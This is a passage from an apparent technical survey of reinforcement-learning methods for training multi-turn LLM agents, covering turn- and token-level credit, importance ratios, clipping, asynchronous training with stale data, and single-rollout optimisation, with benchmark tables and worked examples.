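| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
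| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Li, Zhou and colleagues tried to stop GRPO from crashing on WebShop by dropping the division by the standard deviation, removing the penalty for drifting from the original model, and putting more varied tasks in each batch. Only the last change helped, and it only delayed the crash. Neither kind of PPO crashed.

Turn-PPO's gains over token-level PPO are clear on Sokoban but tiny on WebShop, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. Turn-PPO changes both the critic and the clipping, so these results can't show which change helped.

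### Turn and token credit together (VETTA)

If a whole response gets a single advantage, the line that fixed a bug receives the same credit as the comment above it. An early approach to this problem, *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), trained a critic on whole utterances and used its values to guide a policy-gradient update on tokens.

VETTA, from October 2026, estimates values at both levels. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, give one critic two outputs. One predicts the return before each response, the other before each token. GAE turns both sets of predictions into advantages, and VETTA combines them for token $j$ of turn $k$ as

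$$\hat A_{k,j}=\hat A^{\text{turn}}_k+\alpha\Big(\hat A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j}-\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\hat A^{\text{tok}}_{k,i}\Big),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\alpha$ a weight. Subtracting the average is the centring step. It keeps the average credit of the response equal to the turn advantage, while the token advantages only redistribute credit within the response.

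Suppose A's second program had just three tokens, with token-level predictions of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 before them. VETTA uses no discount and $\lambda=1$ for tokens, so each token's advantage is the final return of 1 minus the prediction. With the turn advantage of +0.4 from above and $\alpha=1$:

| Token | Prediction before it | Token advantage | Plain sum | With centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
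| Second | 0.3 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Third | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

The plain sum counts the episode's success a second time, along with all the luck of the last turn. Centring cancels the return, which is the same for all three tokens, and leaves only differences between the critic's predictions. These differences indicate only roughly which token mattered. The prediction rose after the second token, but the first token gets just as much credit because it also came before the rise.

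Chen, Yang and colleagues compared the methods on four benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on two of them, a version of Sokoban that the model sees as images and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments:

| Method | Sokoban, final reward only | Sokoban, intermediate rewards | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29 | 61 | 38 |
| GiGPO | 64 | 48 | 40 |
| Token-level PPO | 35 | 29 | 41 |
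| Turn-PPO | 78 | 79 | 51 |
| VETTA | 85 | 81 | 52 |

Most of the gain here comes from moving from token to turn credit, which is better evidence for Turn-PPO than its own WebShop results. The other two benchmarks are ALFWorld and WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA completed 95.5% of ALFWorld tasks and Turn-PPO completed 94.3%. On WebShop, VETTA completed 76.0%, GiGPO 75.2% and token-level PPO 74.8%. VETTA's leads over GiGPO were larger with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, at 5.8 points on ALFWorld and 6.4 on WebShop. VETTA's scores come from one trained model per setting, and the reported spreads cover only the randomness in sampling that model's answers.

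On WebShop with the smaller model, centring raised the success rate from 55.0% for the plain sum to 72.8%. Using turn credit alone gave 59.8% with the two-output critic but 68.0% with a critic trained only on turns, so the token part may add as little as 5 points. The weight $\alpha$ also needs tuning for each task. Raising it from 1 to 3 increased the success rate on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8% but reduced it on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8%.

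VETTA's critic keeps only the first 2 of the original model's 28 layers. On ALFWorld, this reduced the critic's computing time per training step from 152 seconds to 20, and the success rate was higher than with all 28 layers.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents MPO, which uses the same centring formula with a single critic output. They also found that, across 16,323 turns of a search agent, differences between turns made up a median of 89.5% of the variation in a token-level critic's predictions within an episode. This is consistent with the case for turns, although it describes the critic's predictions rather than the true chances of success. On BrowseComp-Plus, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.8% with turn credit alone and 48.1% with centred token credit added. SAO, discussed later, provides further evidence for keeping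 token-level values.

### Token, turn and whole-episode ratios

The choice of unit matters for importance ratios too. A token's own ratio, as explained earlier, does not correct for the text before it. The product of the token ratios in a response corrects for the whole response, but still not for earlier turns. That takes the product of all ratios up to the token:

$$\rho_{1:t}=\prod_{t'=1}^{t}\rho_{t'}.$$

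Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, prove that this prefix ratio gives the exact gradient if the advantage is the true one for that token. Including the ratios of later tokens then only adds variance, because their product, given the text so far, averages exactly 1 under the behaviour policy.

The true advantage is rarely known during training. If the advantage is computed from the stored episode's return, as in GRPO, it also depends on the rest of the episode, which the older model wrote. Only the ratio for the whole episode corrects for this.

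The price of a longer product is variance. If the token ratios are independent and each has variance $v$, a product of $n$ of them has variance $(1+v)^n-1$. The table takes $v=0.001$ and an episode of ten 300-token turns:

| Ratio | What it corrects | What stays uncorrected | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | One token's probability | All earlier and later text | 0.001 |
| Turn, product | The whole response | Earlier and later turns | 0.35 |
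| Prefix, product | All text up to the token | Later text | 0.001 to 19 |
| Whole episode, product | Everything | Nothing | 19 |
| Turn, geometric mean | Nothing exactly | Even the response itself | about 0.000003 |

With a variance of 19, a few episodes with huge ratios can dominate a batch. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this as a smaller effective sample size and warns that ratios can span several orders of magnitude in long agent episodes.

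The geometric mean avoids the problem by taking the $n$-th root of the product. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each, the product is about 21,000 but the geometric mean is 1.01. The mean is a stable measure of how far the model has drifted per token, which is useful for deciding what to clip. It is badly biased as a correction in this case, because the text has become about 21,000 times as likely.

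Token ratios are a good approximation as long as the two models are very close. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) derives this by writing each ratio as $1+\epsilon_t$ and dropping all products of the small terms:

$$\prod_t(1+\epsilon_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\epsilon_t.$$

For 1,000 tokens that are each 0.01% more likely, the approximation gives 1.1 and the exact product is 1.105. At 1% each, the approximation gives 11, while the exact product is about 21,000.

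### Why clipping tokens is not enough

Clipping each token doesn't reproduce the correction for the whole episode, as Li, Cao and colleagues point out in their paper on RTPO. In general,

$$\prod_t\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\neq\prod_t\rho_t.$$

In the example with 1,000 tokens, every ratio of 1.01 lies well inside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping changes nothing, although the whole text is now 21,000 times as likely. Clipping can also change a product that needs no correction. If one token has a ratio of 2 and another a ratio of 0.5, their product is 1, but clipping both gives 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. PPO weights each token's update by that token's ratio alone, without multiplying the clipped ratios together.

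Ren and colleagues derive a guarantee on how much an update improves the policy, and it is weaker with token ratios than with turn ratios, which multiply the token ratios over a turn. A weaker worst-case guarantee need not mean worse training, but when they replaced turn ratios with token ratios in MPO, scores fell on every benchmark at both model sizes. On BrowseComp-Plus, the smaller model fell from 48.1% to 45.7% and the larger from 50.3% to 48.3%. They trained each setting once.

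Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested the prefix ratio on competition mathematics, where the model could run Python code over up to five turns. A fixed clipping range works poorly for this ratio because the logarithm of a product of $t$ ratios has a spread that grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt t$. Fixed limits clipped up to 20% of late tokens and almost no early ones, so their method, CTPO, widens the limits in proportion to $\sqrt t$. Averaged over four contests, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 58.8% of problems with CTPO, 55.5% with GSPO's geometric mean over the whole episode and 54.6% with GRPO's token ratios. The prefix ratio with fixed limits reached only 55.7%, so almost all of CTPO's lead over GSPO depended on widening the limits.

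### SORL's turn-level ratio

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) motivate SORL with a failed training run, in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with token-level PPO. Between steps 250 and 300, the critic's advantages began to vary wildly and the share of valid tool calls fell sharply. The gradient then exploded and the success rate collapsed.

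They also looked at which tokens PPO had clipped shortly before a collapse. Most were formatting symbols, such as the angle brackets that mark a search query. These symbols occur in every response, so noisy updates to them add up. Once the model stops writing them correctly, its searches fail.

SORL gives all tokens in a turn the same ratio, the geometric mean of their token ratios:

$$w_k=\Big(\prod_{t\in\text{turn }k}\rho_t\Big)^{1/n_k}.$$

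One odd bracket can then no longer produce a huge ratio by itself. SORL's critic still gives each token its own advantage, but differentiating the shared ratio averages these advantages over the turn. Without clipping, the advantages of +0.5, +0.5 and +0.2 from the VETTA example would all become +0.4. MPO preserves each token's own advantage by treating the other tokens' ratios as constants when it differentiates.

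On the search task, the turn-level ratio reduced the gradient norm by several orders of magnitude, but training remained unstable. Spikes of about 1,000 to 2,000 still occurred, and the success rate dropped sharply when they did.

### Clipping-triggered normalisation

To deal with the remaining spikes, SORL uses clipping as a warning sign. Clipping removes some tokens' contributions from the gradient. SORL computes what those contributions would have added up to, calls the result $C$, and divides the remaining gradient $g$ by its size:

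$$g_{\text{SORL}}=\frac{g}{\max(\lVert C\rVert,\,1)}.$$

If the removed part has a norm of 20, the gradient shrinks to a twentieth, but if the norm is 1 or less, the gradient doesn't change. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues had found that this norm tended to rise with the norm of the PPO gradient, and reasoned that heavy clipping is a sign of a batch that no longer fits the current model.

The rule shrinks the useful updates in a batch along with the harmful ones. It also misses tokens with a negative advantage and a very large ratio, because PPO's clipping doesn't apply to them and so they don't count towards $C$. The geometric mean makes such ratios rarer in the PPO version of SORL.

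### Search results

Li, Elmahdy and colleagues trained agents on Natural Questions, whose questions usually need one search, and HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts. Episodes had at most three turns. Token-level PPO improved quickly on both datasets, then collapsed to well below its peak. SORL's version of PPO also improved quickly but held its level to the end. The results are learning curves averaged over three runs, without a table of final scores, so they are evidence of stability more than of higher peak accuracy.

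The data in these runs was at most one update old, because each batch of 512 episodes supplied only two updates. With four updates per batch, PPO again deteriorated sharply and SORL stayed stable. Ordinary gradient clipping, which caps the size of every update, delayed PPO's collapse but did not prevent it, whereas SORL was stable with or without it.

In a separate comparison without the normalisation, a ratio for each turn gave faster learning and a higher final success rate than one ratio for the whole episode. But the normalisation may matter at least as much to SORL as the turn-level ratio. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues also added the normalisation to GRPO while keeping its token ratios. This version stayed stable on Natural Questions, while ordinary GRPO and GSPO did not. On five sets of medical questions, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the same version averaged 55.3%, compared with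 53.9% for the PPO version with turn ratios and 51.6% for GSPO.

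## Training while episodes are still being generated (AReaL)

SORL's search agents learned from data at most one update old. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system in which the model keeps generating episodes while its weights change, so the data can be much older. The paper tests the system on mathematics and coding problems that the model answers in a single turn, and later projects applied the same ideas to agents.

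### Why processors stand idle

In synchronous training, the model finishes a whole batch of episodes before the weights change, so every update waits for the slowest episode. The conference slides for *AReaL* give an example in which most outputs in a batch take 10 minutes but one takes two hours. For most of those two hours, nearly all the GPUs have little or nothing to do.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, estimated the waste in a synchronous run on mathematics problems as

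$$\text{idle share}=1-\frac{\text{average length}}{\text{greatest length}}.$$

The idle share was about 74% at step 20 and grew as the responses got longer. At step 100, the longest response had 30,720 tokens and the average one had 3,536, so the idle share was 88.5%. Waiting for web pages to load or test suites to finish adds further delays to agent episodes.

### Generating and training at the same time

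AReaL divides the GPUs into two groups. Three quarters of them generate text and the rest train the model:

1. The generating GPUs start a new output as soon as an old one finishes.
2. The training GPUs update the weights whenever they have enough finished outputs for a batch.
3. The generating GPUs then interrupt their unfinished outputs, load the new weights and continue each output from where it stopped.

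After each interruption, the model has to process the text so far again with its new weights. Even so, interrupting increased generation speed by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with letting every output finish before updating the weights.

A single output can now contain text from several versions of the model. The system can still compute the importance ratio for each token because it stores the probability the token had when it was generated. The behaviour policy $\mu$ for each token is the version that generated it.

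To keep the data from getting too old, AReaL limits how far generation can run ahead of training. Let $N$ be the number of outputs started so far, $B$ the batch size and $i$ the number of updates made. A new output may start only if

$$\Big\lfloor\frac{N-1}{B}\Big\rfloor\le i+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the staleness limit and the brackets mean rounding down. With batches of 100, ten updates made and $\eta=4$, the model may have started 1,500 outputs. Training has used 1,000 of them, so up to 500 can be unfinished or waiting. If training uses outputs in the order they started, the newest one enters the fifteenth batch, when it is four updates old. With $\eta=0$ the system is back to synchronous training.

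The rule is based on the number of outputs, not their ages. AReaL uses older outputs first, but a very slow episode can still exceed the age limit when faster ones finish before it.

### Clipping around a recent model

Ordinary PPO handles old data badly because it clips around the model that generated the data. Suppose the token from earlier had probability 0.10 when it was generated, and other updates have since raised this to 0.15. The importance ratio is already 1.5, above the usual limit of 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient if its advantage is positive. If its advantage is negative, PPO can keep lowering its probability to 0.08, about half the current value.

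AReaL uses a decoupled objective, which Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman had proposed in 2021. It brings in a third model, the proximal policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, which is the model as it stood at the start of the current update:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\big(u\hat A,\;\operatorname{clip}(u,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)\Big],\qquad u=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

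The factor $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\mu$ corrects for the data having come from an older policy. Clipping applies only to $u$, which measures how much the policy has changed during the current update. For the example token, the factor is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. Clipping starts when the token's probability rises above 0.18 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.12 if it is negative. Multiplying the two ratios gives the usual importance ratio, so only the clipping differs from PPO.

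### Speed and accuracy

Fu and colleagues compared AReaL with a synchronous version of the same system. The scores are the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, or on LiveCodeBench:

| Model and task | Untrained | Synchronous | Hours | AReaL | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 29.3 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.2 | 14.8 |
| 7B, mathematics | 54.3 | 63.0 | 57.7 | 63.1 | 25.4 |
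| 14B, code | 53.4 | 56.7 | 48.8 | 58.1 | 21.9 |
| 32B, code | 57.4 | 61.2 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 31.1 |

The largest speedup, 2.77 times, is for the smallest model, compared with AReaL's own synchronous version. Verl, a widely used synchronous system, was faster than that version. Compared with verl, the speedup is 2.3 times for the smallest model and about 1.5 times for the 32-billion-parameter model.

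They also trained the smallest model with different staleness limits, with and without the decoupled objective. Its AIME 2024 scores were:

| Staleness limit | Ordinary PPO | Decoupled objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| None | 34.0 | 36.9 |

The score of 23.3 does not fit the scores around it, so that run may have gone wrong. Apart from that run, ordinary PPO gets noticeably worse from a staleness limit of 2 upwards, while the decoupled objective performs steadily up to a limit of about 8 and then gets worse too. Allowing very old data also adds little speed. Training used about 129,000 tokens per second with no staleness, 357,000 with a limit of 2 and 372,000 with a limit of 8.

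### Multi-turn web agents (AsyncWebRL)

*AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the decoupled objective to train agents that operate real websites from screenshots. Its 8-billion-parameter model had 10, 20 or 30 turns per task, depending on difficulty. The system processed about 3,100 episodes per hour, 2.4 to 2.9 times as many as WebGym, the fastest open synchronous system for such agents. With a staleness limit of 2, tokens were about 1.5 updates old on average.

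A comparison run used a single ratio between the current model and the model that generated the data. Early in training, it clipped about twice as many tokens as the decoupled run, and its reward rose much more slowly. The correction therefore also helps over many turns, although the comparison has only one run of each method.

The full method solved 45.4% of test tasks, compared with 42.9% for WebGym, which learned only from successful episodes. When Bai and colleagues trained asynchronously with a similar loss function, the agent solved only 39.3%. They attribute this 3.6-point drop from WebGym to importance sampling. The full method's gain over WebGym probably comes from switching to GRPO, which also learns from failures.

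With GRPO, dividing each episode's loss by its number of turns made the penalty per token about 2.4 times weaker for failures, because failed episodes averaged 12.5 turns and successful ones 5.1. Dividing by a constant instead gave shorter episodes with the same success rate. Every turn still got the advantage of the whole episode, so none of these changes gives a useful click more credit than a useless one in the same episode.

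### How an episode gets old

Suppose the weights change every 10 minutes. An episode starts at minute 0, just after an update, and ends at minute 45. Training uses it at minute 62. The weights changed four times while the model was generating the episode, at minutes 10, 20, 30 and 40, and twice more while it waited, at minutes 50 and 60. Its staleness, counted from its first tokens, is therefore 6.

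With AReaL's interruptions, the later tokens are fresher. The model wrote the last five minutes of text with the weights from minute 40, so that text is only two updates old. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, average over all $T$ tokens and separate the two causes:

$$\bar k=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{generation}}+\underbrace{j-c}_{\text{waiting}}.$$

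Here $v_t$ is the model version that generated token $t$, $c$ is the version in training when the episode finished, and $j$ is the version when the episode is used for training. If the model generates tokens at a constant rate, the average staleness in the example is 4.2, 2.2 from generation and 2 from waiting.

DORA, a system from the Chinese company Meituan, uses the same weights from the start of each episode to its end. All the tokens in the example would then be six updates old, but the GPUs don't have to reprocess long texts after each update. Some GPUs keep running older versions of the weights until their last episodes are done. On 128 GPUs, DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training and 1.11 times as many as a system that switches weights partway through episodes.

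### What staleness does to credit

Neither objective updates the return, which still measures how the episode went under the older model. This matters most for early turns, because their credit depends on everything the model did afterwards.

Take the bug that shows up only in a log file. Guessing twice succeeds 36% of the time, and a model that reads the log and then repairs the program succeeds 90% of the time. But suppose the older model understood logs poorly and succeeded only 20% of the time after reading one. In its episodes, reading the log does worse than guessing:

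| First action | Success with the older model | Success with the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Read the log | 0.20 | 0.90 |

An update on the old episodes makes the model less likely to read the log, even though it has just learned to use it. The ratio for the tokens that open the log corrects only for how often the older model opened it, not for the poor repairs that followed.

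Including the repair's ratio would correct this on average. Successful repairs are now 4.5 times as likely after reading the log, so weighting by the ratio gives 4.5 × 0.20 = 0.90. Over many turns, though, the product of the ratios has the enormous variance described earlier.

The old episodes also contain states in different proportions than the current model would produce, and token ratios don't correct this, as explained earlier. GiGPO and critics have both problems, because they too estimate a state's value from what older versions of the model did after reaching it.

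Hu, Liu and colleagues derive a bound that contains both approximations. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$, and $\alpha_m$ the share of the batch that version $w_m$ generated. Then

$$J(\pi_\theta)-\sum_m\alpha_m J(\pi_{w_m})\;\ge\;\sum_m\alpha_m L_m-\frac{2\gamma K\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C.$$

$L_m$ is the estimated improvement over version $w_m$, calculated from that version's own states and advantages. $K$ is the staleness limit, $\delta$ is the most that one update can change the action probabilities in any state, and $C$ is a bound on the average advantage. The penalty for using the wrong states is proportional to $K$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction is 19,800 times $K\delta$, so the overall bound is far too loose to use for choosing $K$.

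The left side compares the new model with the average of the older versions, because the advantages measure improvement over those versions. An update can therefore satisfy the bound and still leave the model worse than it was before the update. In the log example, guessing more often would have improved the older model.

### Whether older episodes are worse data

In DORA's training logs, the model solved 58.9% of problems in data with a staleness of 0 and 55.6% in data with a staleness of 1. Hu, Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to harder problems, which need longer responses that have more time to become stale. The stale responses were 47% longer at the median. When the researchers grouped problems by similar difficulty, the gap shrank to at most 0.6 points in any group.

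That comparison is weaker than it looks because it measures difficulty by the pass rate itself. Two sets of problems with pass rates between 50% and 75% will have similar averages whatever staleness does, because a problem whose pass rate fell due to staleness would move to a harder group. A better argument is that the model was improving by only about 0.11 points per step, so a version one update older should solve almost as many problems.

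But even identical pass rates would not show that stale data is harmless. They measure how well the older model solved problems, while training depends on which actions would help the current model. The training reward curves are more relevant. With a staleness limit of 3, DORA's reward stayed close to that of synchronous training over 100 steps. A system whose data was only one update old ended with a lower reward, so something other than staleness must also have differed between these runs.

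Li, Ling and colleagues tested the effect of staleness on learning more directly in September 2026. In their Stale-k tests, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, changing only the maximum staleness $k$ of the responses used. Larger values of $k$ slowed early learning, most clearly at $k=8$, and scores on AIME 2024 showed a similar trend. However, these tests compared learning per update, and asynchronous updates can be faster. With a 4-billion-parameter model on six GPUs, an asynchronous update took 26 seconds and a synchronous one took 97, so a model trained asynchronously can learn less from each update and still improve more in the same amount of time.

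In the longer comparison on six mathematics benchmarks, asynchronous training with a limit of about 8 averaged 36.3%, and synchronous training averaged 41.1%. The gap was much wider when a smaller model could also run Python code over several turns, with 29.2% for asynchronous training and 45.1% for synchronous. This is consistent with stale returns doing more harm over many turns, but the two experiments used different models, and the multi-turn runs also divided their batches differently.

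### Limiting the most extreme tokens

Most tokens have almost the same probability under the old and new models, but a few have changed a lot. *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2025) introduced M2PO, which targets those few. It averages $(\log\rho_t)^2$ over a batch and leaves out the most extreme tokens until the average falls below a threshold, such as 0.04. If 1% of the tokens in a batch have a ratio of 10, they alone add 0.053 to the average, which puts it over that threshold. Tokens that are not removed can still contribute to the update, however old they are. In experiments by Li, Ling and colleagues, M2PO raised the score of asynchronous training from 36.3% to 38.8% on single-turn problems and from 29.2% to 39.1% with Python, though both scores are still below those of synchronous training.

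Staleness-adaptive clipping keeps the extreme tokens but clips them sooner. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, find the value $q$ that 90% of the batch's $|\log\rho_t|$ values don't exceed. For the other tokens, they multiply the clipping range by

$$\frac{1}{1+(|\log\rho_t|/q)^2}.$$

Suppose $q=0.05$ and a token has a ratio of 1.15. The factor is 0.11, so the upper limit drops from 1.2 to about 1.02. If the token has a positive advantage, training no longer makes it more likely. The lower limit doesn't change, and updates that move the token back towards its old probability still apply.

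They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, sending new weights to the generating GPUs after every update or after every eight. The table shows the best AIME 2024 score of each run:

| Method | Every update | Every 8 updates |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.3 | 30.2, then collapsed |
| GRPO with adaptive clipping | 32.7 | 32.1 |
| GSPO | 32.3 | 31.5, then collapsed |
| GSPO with adaptive clipping | 34.2 | 32.7 |

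The avoided collapses are more convincing than the small differences between the best scores, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. In one run with the longer interval, the score peaked near 34% and fell to about 14% by step 449. Adaptive clipping can prevent an old token from changing the model too much, but the token's advantage may still have the wrong sign.

### When the software disagrees

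The mismatch between generating and training software, mentioned earlier, arises because the generating software is built for speed. It may round numbers more coarsely or add them up in a different order. Yang and colleagues separate this effect from that of weight updates:

$$\log\rho_t=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\pi_{\text{then}}}}_{\text{weight updates}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{then}}}{\mu}}_{\text{software}}.$$

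The training software computes $\pi_{\text{now}}$ with the current weights and $\pi_{\text{then}}$ with the weights that generated the token. Suppose the generating software gave a token probability 0.10, the training software gives it 0.11 with the same weights, and updates have since raised this to 0.132. The ratio of the current probability to the one recorded at generation is then 1.32, which is 1.2 from the updates times 1.1 from the difference in software. A staleness limit can't remove the factor of 1.1, but the decoupled objective prevents it from affecting the clipping, because the training software computes both probabilities in $u$.

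The disagreement can be larger in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts a token goes through. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model asynchronously, generating text with 8-bit numbers and training with 16-bit ones. Without correction, GRPO collapsed after about 100 steps, and its responses shrank from roughly 6,000 tokens to 2,000.

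A common remedy is to record the experts chosen during generation and force the training software to use them too. Yang and colleagues found that this reduced the mismatch in most of their runs. Jin and colleagues object that experts the current model would have chosen then get no gradient from that token. They instead drop the 8% of responses whose choice of experts differs most between the two programs, comparing responses of similar length, and cap the importance ratios of the rest at 2. Their best asynchronous scores were:

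| Correction | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| Forced experts | 68.7 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| Capped ratios | 65.0 | 54.8 | 53.7 |
| Capped ratios and dropped responses | 71.2 | 59.6 | 53.0 |

These experiments had stale data as well as mismatched software, so they can't show how much harm each did.

### Discarding stale episodes

Discarding every episode that exceeds the staleness limit removes long tasks first. If the model is updated every 10 minutes and the limit is 4 updates, an episode that takes 50 minutes or more is already too stale when it ends. If hard tasks take longer, the model trains mostly on easy ones.

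Li, Ling and colleagues saw signs of this. Among problems that a fixed model solved with Python, those with lower success rates tended to have staler episodes. When they filtered episodes by staleness alone, the training reward rose late in the run above that of synchronous training, which suggests that the remaining problems were easier.

Many of the lost problems would have been useful, since GRPO needs rewards that vary within a group. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a pass rate of $p$, a group's reward variance is $4p(1-p)$, which is greatest when half the attempts succeed. In DORA's logs, problems with 4 to 11 correct attempts out of 16 had a variance of about 1 and an average staleness of about 1, compared with 0.25 and 0.87 for the easiest problems. DORA discards no episodes and instead waits for the oldest version's last episodes before letting generation move further ahead.

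Li, Ling and colleagues' method, PACE, discards episodes only when too many are waiting. Each update makes every queued episode staler, and a long queue doesn't speed up training. To choose which episodes to drop, PACE counts in full the staleness an episode gains while waiting, but discounts the staleness it gains during generation if the newer model still gives the text written so far about the same probability. A long episode can therefore stay in the data if the updates made during its generation barely changed that probability.

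| Training | Single turn, 8B model | Several turns with Python, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1 | 45.1 |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| PACE, staleness without the discount | 39.2 | 45.8 |
| PACE | 41.3 | 47.9 |

The discount added about two points in both settings. It can still miss errors in credit assignment, because it depends only on whether the model would still write the same text. In the log example, the command that opens the file might be as likely as before even though its consequences have completely changed.

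Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another way to keep long episodes, used for a 250-billion-parameter model trained on agent tasks. Upstage keeps an episode if a large enough share of its tokens is within the staleness limit, and masks the tokens at the beginning that exceed the limit. With a limit of 4, this method would mask the first 20 minutes of the 45-minute episode and train the model on the remaining 56% of its text.

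The mask covers the opening turns, where the agent decides how to approach the task. Those turns would get credit only when the episode is short or fresh enough that they aren't masked, so the model would learn how to begin a task mostly from short episodes.

Short episodes also dominate at the start of training because they finish first. Upstage therefore generates several batches' worth of episodes before the first update. It then sorts the waiting episodes by length and fills each batch from the full range of lengths, taking the stalest episodes of each length first. GRPO adds a further delay because it waits for every attempt at the same task. SAO avoids this delay by using one episode per task.

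## One episode per task under asynchronous training (SAO)

The Chinese company Zhipu AI used a group baseline when it trained GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from February 2026, on agent tasks. For GLM-5.2, it switched to single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), which scores each episode with a critic and so needs only one episode per task.

### Exact tokens and two-sided masking (GLM-5)

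GLM-5 learned from more than 10,000 software-engineering tasks, along with terminal and search tasks. Some GPUs generated episodes while others updated the weights, much as in AReaL (*GLM-5*, 2026). An episode's advantage was its reward minus its group's average reward.

An importance ratio is meaningful only if the training software receives exactly the tokens that the model generated. Many agent programs pass along text instead, and the training software can split it into different tokens. For example, if the model generated "un" and "lock" but the training software gets the single token "unlock", the stored probabilities no longer match the tokens. GLM-5's system avoids this by recording the token IDs at generation and training on those.

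It also replaces PPO's clipping with a two-sided mask:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(\rho_t)\,\hat A_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\big],\qquad f(\rho)=\begin{cases}\rho & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon_\ell<\rho<1+\varepsilon_h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ uses the probability stored at generation. To save computation, GLM-5 leaves out the third model in AReaL's decoupled objective.

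The mask removes any token outside the range, whatever the sign of its advantage. The table shows how strongly each rule weights a token's update, using the usual PPO range and the range from SAO's mathematics runs:

| Advantage | Ratio | PPO, 0.8 to 1.2 | Mask, 0.7 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 50 | 50 | 0 |

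In the first row, the mask is more permissive than PPO. In the second, it discards an update that would have moved the token's probability back towards its old value. The last row is the case that Xue and colleagues linked to exploding gradients.

GLM-5's system also drops episodes whose oldest tokens exceed a staleness limit and episodes that failed because the test environment crashed. Either can leave a group incomplete. If more than half of a group's attempts remain valid after a crash, the system fills the gaps with copies of them. Otherwise, it drops the group. With five valid attempts out of eight, it would add three copies, so some attempts would count more than once.

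### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Suppose one attempt in ten is very slow. A group of eight then contains at least one slow attempt 57% of the time, so most groups have to wait. Suppose also that the weights change every 10 minutes. If seven attempts finish within 45 minutes and the eighth takes two hours, the first seven wait at least 75 minutes and become at least seven updates staler.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, July 2026) presents SAO. Each SAO batch contains one episode from each of 128 tasks, while the paper's GRPO batches contain eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. A finished episode can go straight into the next batch. There are no other attempts at the same task to compare it with, so a critic has to estimate the expected return.

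Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, measured the time this saves. They reproduced SAO without its pretrained critic, which isn't public, and called this version LiSAO. The table gives the hours for 500 training steps on eight GPUs. The tasks were mathematics problems, with or without a Python tool that the model could use over several turns:

| Method | GPUs for training and generation | Without tools | With Python |
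|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 and 4 | 51.5 | 48.7 |
| GRPO | 2 and 6 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| LiSAO | 4 and 4 | 31.8 | 35.5 |

SAO was faster even though it also had to train a critic. Giving GRPO more GPUs for generation closed most of the gap, so a fixed GPU split exaggerates how much groups slow training. GRPO's data was also the stalest. When runs switched from groups to single episodes partway through, staleness dropped sharply.

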